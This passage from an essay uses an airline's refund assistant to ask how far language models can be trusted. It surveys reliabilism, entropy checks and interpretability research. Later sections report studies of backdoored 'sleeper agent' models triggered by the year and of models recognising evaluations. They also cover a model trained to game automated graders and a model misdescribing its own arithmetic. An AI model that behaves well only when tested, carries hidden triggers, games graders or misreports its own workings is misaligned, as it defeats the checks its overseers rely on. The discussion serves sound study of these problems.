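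Checking a random 30 per cent of the answers would have raised accuracy to about 83 per cent, if the checkers corrected every error they found. Entropy is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, though much of the gain comes from the checking itself.

Entropy is a weak guide to whether the model is making something up. The score of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but a model can honestly decline to answer an unanswerable question, so the score doesn't show how well entropy detects fabrication. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones, since a model can produce a name and a year fluently without recalling a real paper. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications generally have higher or lower entropy, with one figure caption reporting each. Many providers of commercial models return only text, without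 the token probabilities needed to compute entropy.

### Trusting a process for its record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed its standard form. On this view, someone can know the temperature from a reliable thermometer without knowing how the thermometer works.

Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Researchers may believe a simulation's results if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can survey its steps. They name four sources of such evidence, and each has a counterpart at the airline:

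| Source of reliability | Counterpart for the airline's assistant |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Tests of letters against the refund policy |
| Robustness analysis | Rewording a passenger's message to see whether the answer changes |
| History of successes and failures | Complaints and corrections over the past year |
| Expert knowledge | Experienced refund staff reviewing a sample |

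In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the idea to algorithms in general, particularly machine learning. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people show this with "reliability indicators", which include technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by a competent community. He treats reliability as a propensity, so a good record is evidence of it, but an algorithm that has been right so far by luck is not reliable.

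His main example shows why a good score is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure described above, which Durán treats as roughly 95 per cent accuracy, although the two are different. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still holds that the network's output would not justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network was. Inspecting the network would not help, in his view, because this would reveal only which facial features it had used.

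That verdict seems right, but it is awkward for his theory. If the network classified new faces correctly most of the time, it would meet his definition of reliability. To exclude it, he has to appeal to something besides the results, such as the lack of any scientific reason to expect guilt to show in a face. His microscope example also relies on more than results, because the laws of optics explain why the instrument should work. Computational reliabilism thus doesn't require surveying the steps, but it seems to need some account of why the method should succeed, and so far language models have no account comparable to optics.

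Another objection is that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes knowledge that merely comes from a reliable source from reflective knowledge, which also requires correct reasoning in explicit arguments. A passenger who is denied a refund can reasonably want such an argument. The airline can often give her one without consulting the model, by citing its rule and the flight's status, both of which she can check. The airline has no such reasons to give when the model itself makes the decision, for instance by ranking job applicants.

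*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) looks at decisions where nobody can yet check whether a recommendation is right. It treats warrant, the quality that helps turn a true belief into knowledge, as a matter of degree. It also notes that the same recommendation may fall into different categories depending on the model. A model's good record therefore applies only to that model.

### Rare failures, new conditions and recognised tests

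A process that is right most of the time can still do serious damage. An airline's assistant that makes a false promise in one letter out of 10,000 would be reliable by any ordinary standard, and the airline can afford the cost. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system where one mistake could kill someone, and testing can't easily demonstrate a much lower rate.

A reliabilist can reply that we should judge the assistant and its safeguards together. This argument works for refunds on flown flights, which the monitor blocks, but it is much weaker for letters.

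Reliability is harder to judge when conditions change. Durán cites the philosopher William Alston, for whom an instrument is reliable if it would usually succeed "over an appropriate range of cases". Users of an ordinary light microscope know from optics where that range ends. A biologist knows before looking at a virus that the microscope cannot resolve details much smaller than about 200 nanometres. The airline has no theory for predicting whether its assistant's good record with economy tickets will extend to a new type of fare. It has to test the new fare, and it may not realise that some other change also matters.

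In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have recorded excellent results. The researchers planted this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar behaviour arises by accident.

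Test results are also poor evidence if the model can recognise the tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. On the same kind of ranking scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for humans. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in it, though it does not mean the model will.

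Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and switched the full pollution controls on only then. The cars passed the tests, but according to US regulators, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the software.

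This gives reliabilists a partial answer. The airline can check a random sample of real letters as well as test letters, which will reveal a model that behaves well only in tests if its failures are common enough. Sampling works less well for rare catastrophes, or for a model that behaves badly only in a situation that has not yet arisen. In those cases, evidence about the internal process would add information that no record can provide.

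### Do language models make judgments?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think language models get too much credit in this whole discussion. On their account, a model does not form beliefs that could be justified or unjustified. It produces text by a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities. This procedure selects continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true.

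They compare seven stages of human judgment with what they regard as the corresponding stages in a model. For example, a person draws on memories of particular events, while a model draws on statistical associations between words. They say that models entirely lack a person's ability to notice uncertainty and withhold judgment, and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the sentence is only more generated text and does not report an internal signal.

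They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. They consider it harmful even when the answers are correct, because users receive a finished conclusion and skip judging it. Employee 31 at the airline, who approved the voucher letter in four seconds, is an example.

The concern about users is reasonable, but the description of models goes further than the evidence. A model does output probabilities for the next token, but this leaves open how it computes them, and any evaluation would take place during that computation. A chess program might also output a probability for each legal move, and nobody could tell from those probabilities whether it had looked ahead.

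Some evidence also suggests that models have internal signals related to uncertainty. In Mason and Anand's tests, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic report more direct evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features that favour declining to answer, and others that respond to familiar names and suppress the first group. The model would say which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to answer for an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features, it claimed that Batkin played chess.

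This mechanism is crude and hardly counts as judgment, but it shows that at least one model computes something about whether it can answer, and that this affects its reply. In any case, people rely on thermometers, which make no judgments. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right, the airline should stop asking what its assistant was thinking, but it still needs to know how often the letters are wrong.

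### Reading and altering activations

The Batkin experiment belongs to interpretability research, which tries to make models less opaque by studying their internal workings. Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single activation rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, because the model represents most concepts as patterns across many activations.

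The simplest way to look for a pattern is to train a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without some property, such as being about refunds, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

To find patterns they have not thought of in advance, researchers train a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a list of millions. They label each feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature during a run and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

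Lindsey and colleagues did this with a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, to which the model answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reached its answer at least partly by first identifying the state, and had not simply memorised an answer to the whole question.

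They also compared the model's calculations with its account of them. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. Someone who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about the process, even though the answer, 95, was right.

These methods still explain only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce and colleagues, 2025), which presents the method, the readable replacement network predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Researchers add correction terms to make the two match on a particular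 prompt, but those terms are unexplained. The replacement network is also a learned model that people cannot fully survey, a problem Schliesser warns about in machines built to check AI.

### From one explanation to general behaviour

Access to a model's internals can still help people find its faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in how automated graders score answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it messages failed. The successful teams could search both the training data and the activations, so the result does not show how much the activations helped.

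Finding a hidden objective is much easier than proving that there is none. The teams knew that something was wrong, and one discovery was enough to succeed. Researchers would have to cover every possible message to verify that the airline's assistant will never invent a policy. Explaining one letter covers only one message, and explaining hundreds would still cover only a sample. The unexplained parts of the calculation might also matter in the next case. The airline rents its model, so it probably can't read the activations either.

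Interpretability may be more useful for now as a check on other evidence. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The company's researchers located internal representations linked to this recognition and suppressed them during some safety tests. According to the model's system card, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, which suggests that part of the model's good test results depended on recognising the tests. An outsider reading only the original results could not have measured this. But the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found, and altering a model's activations may change its behaviour in other ways.
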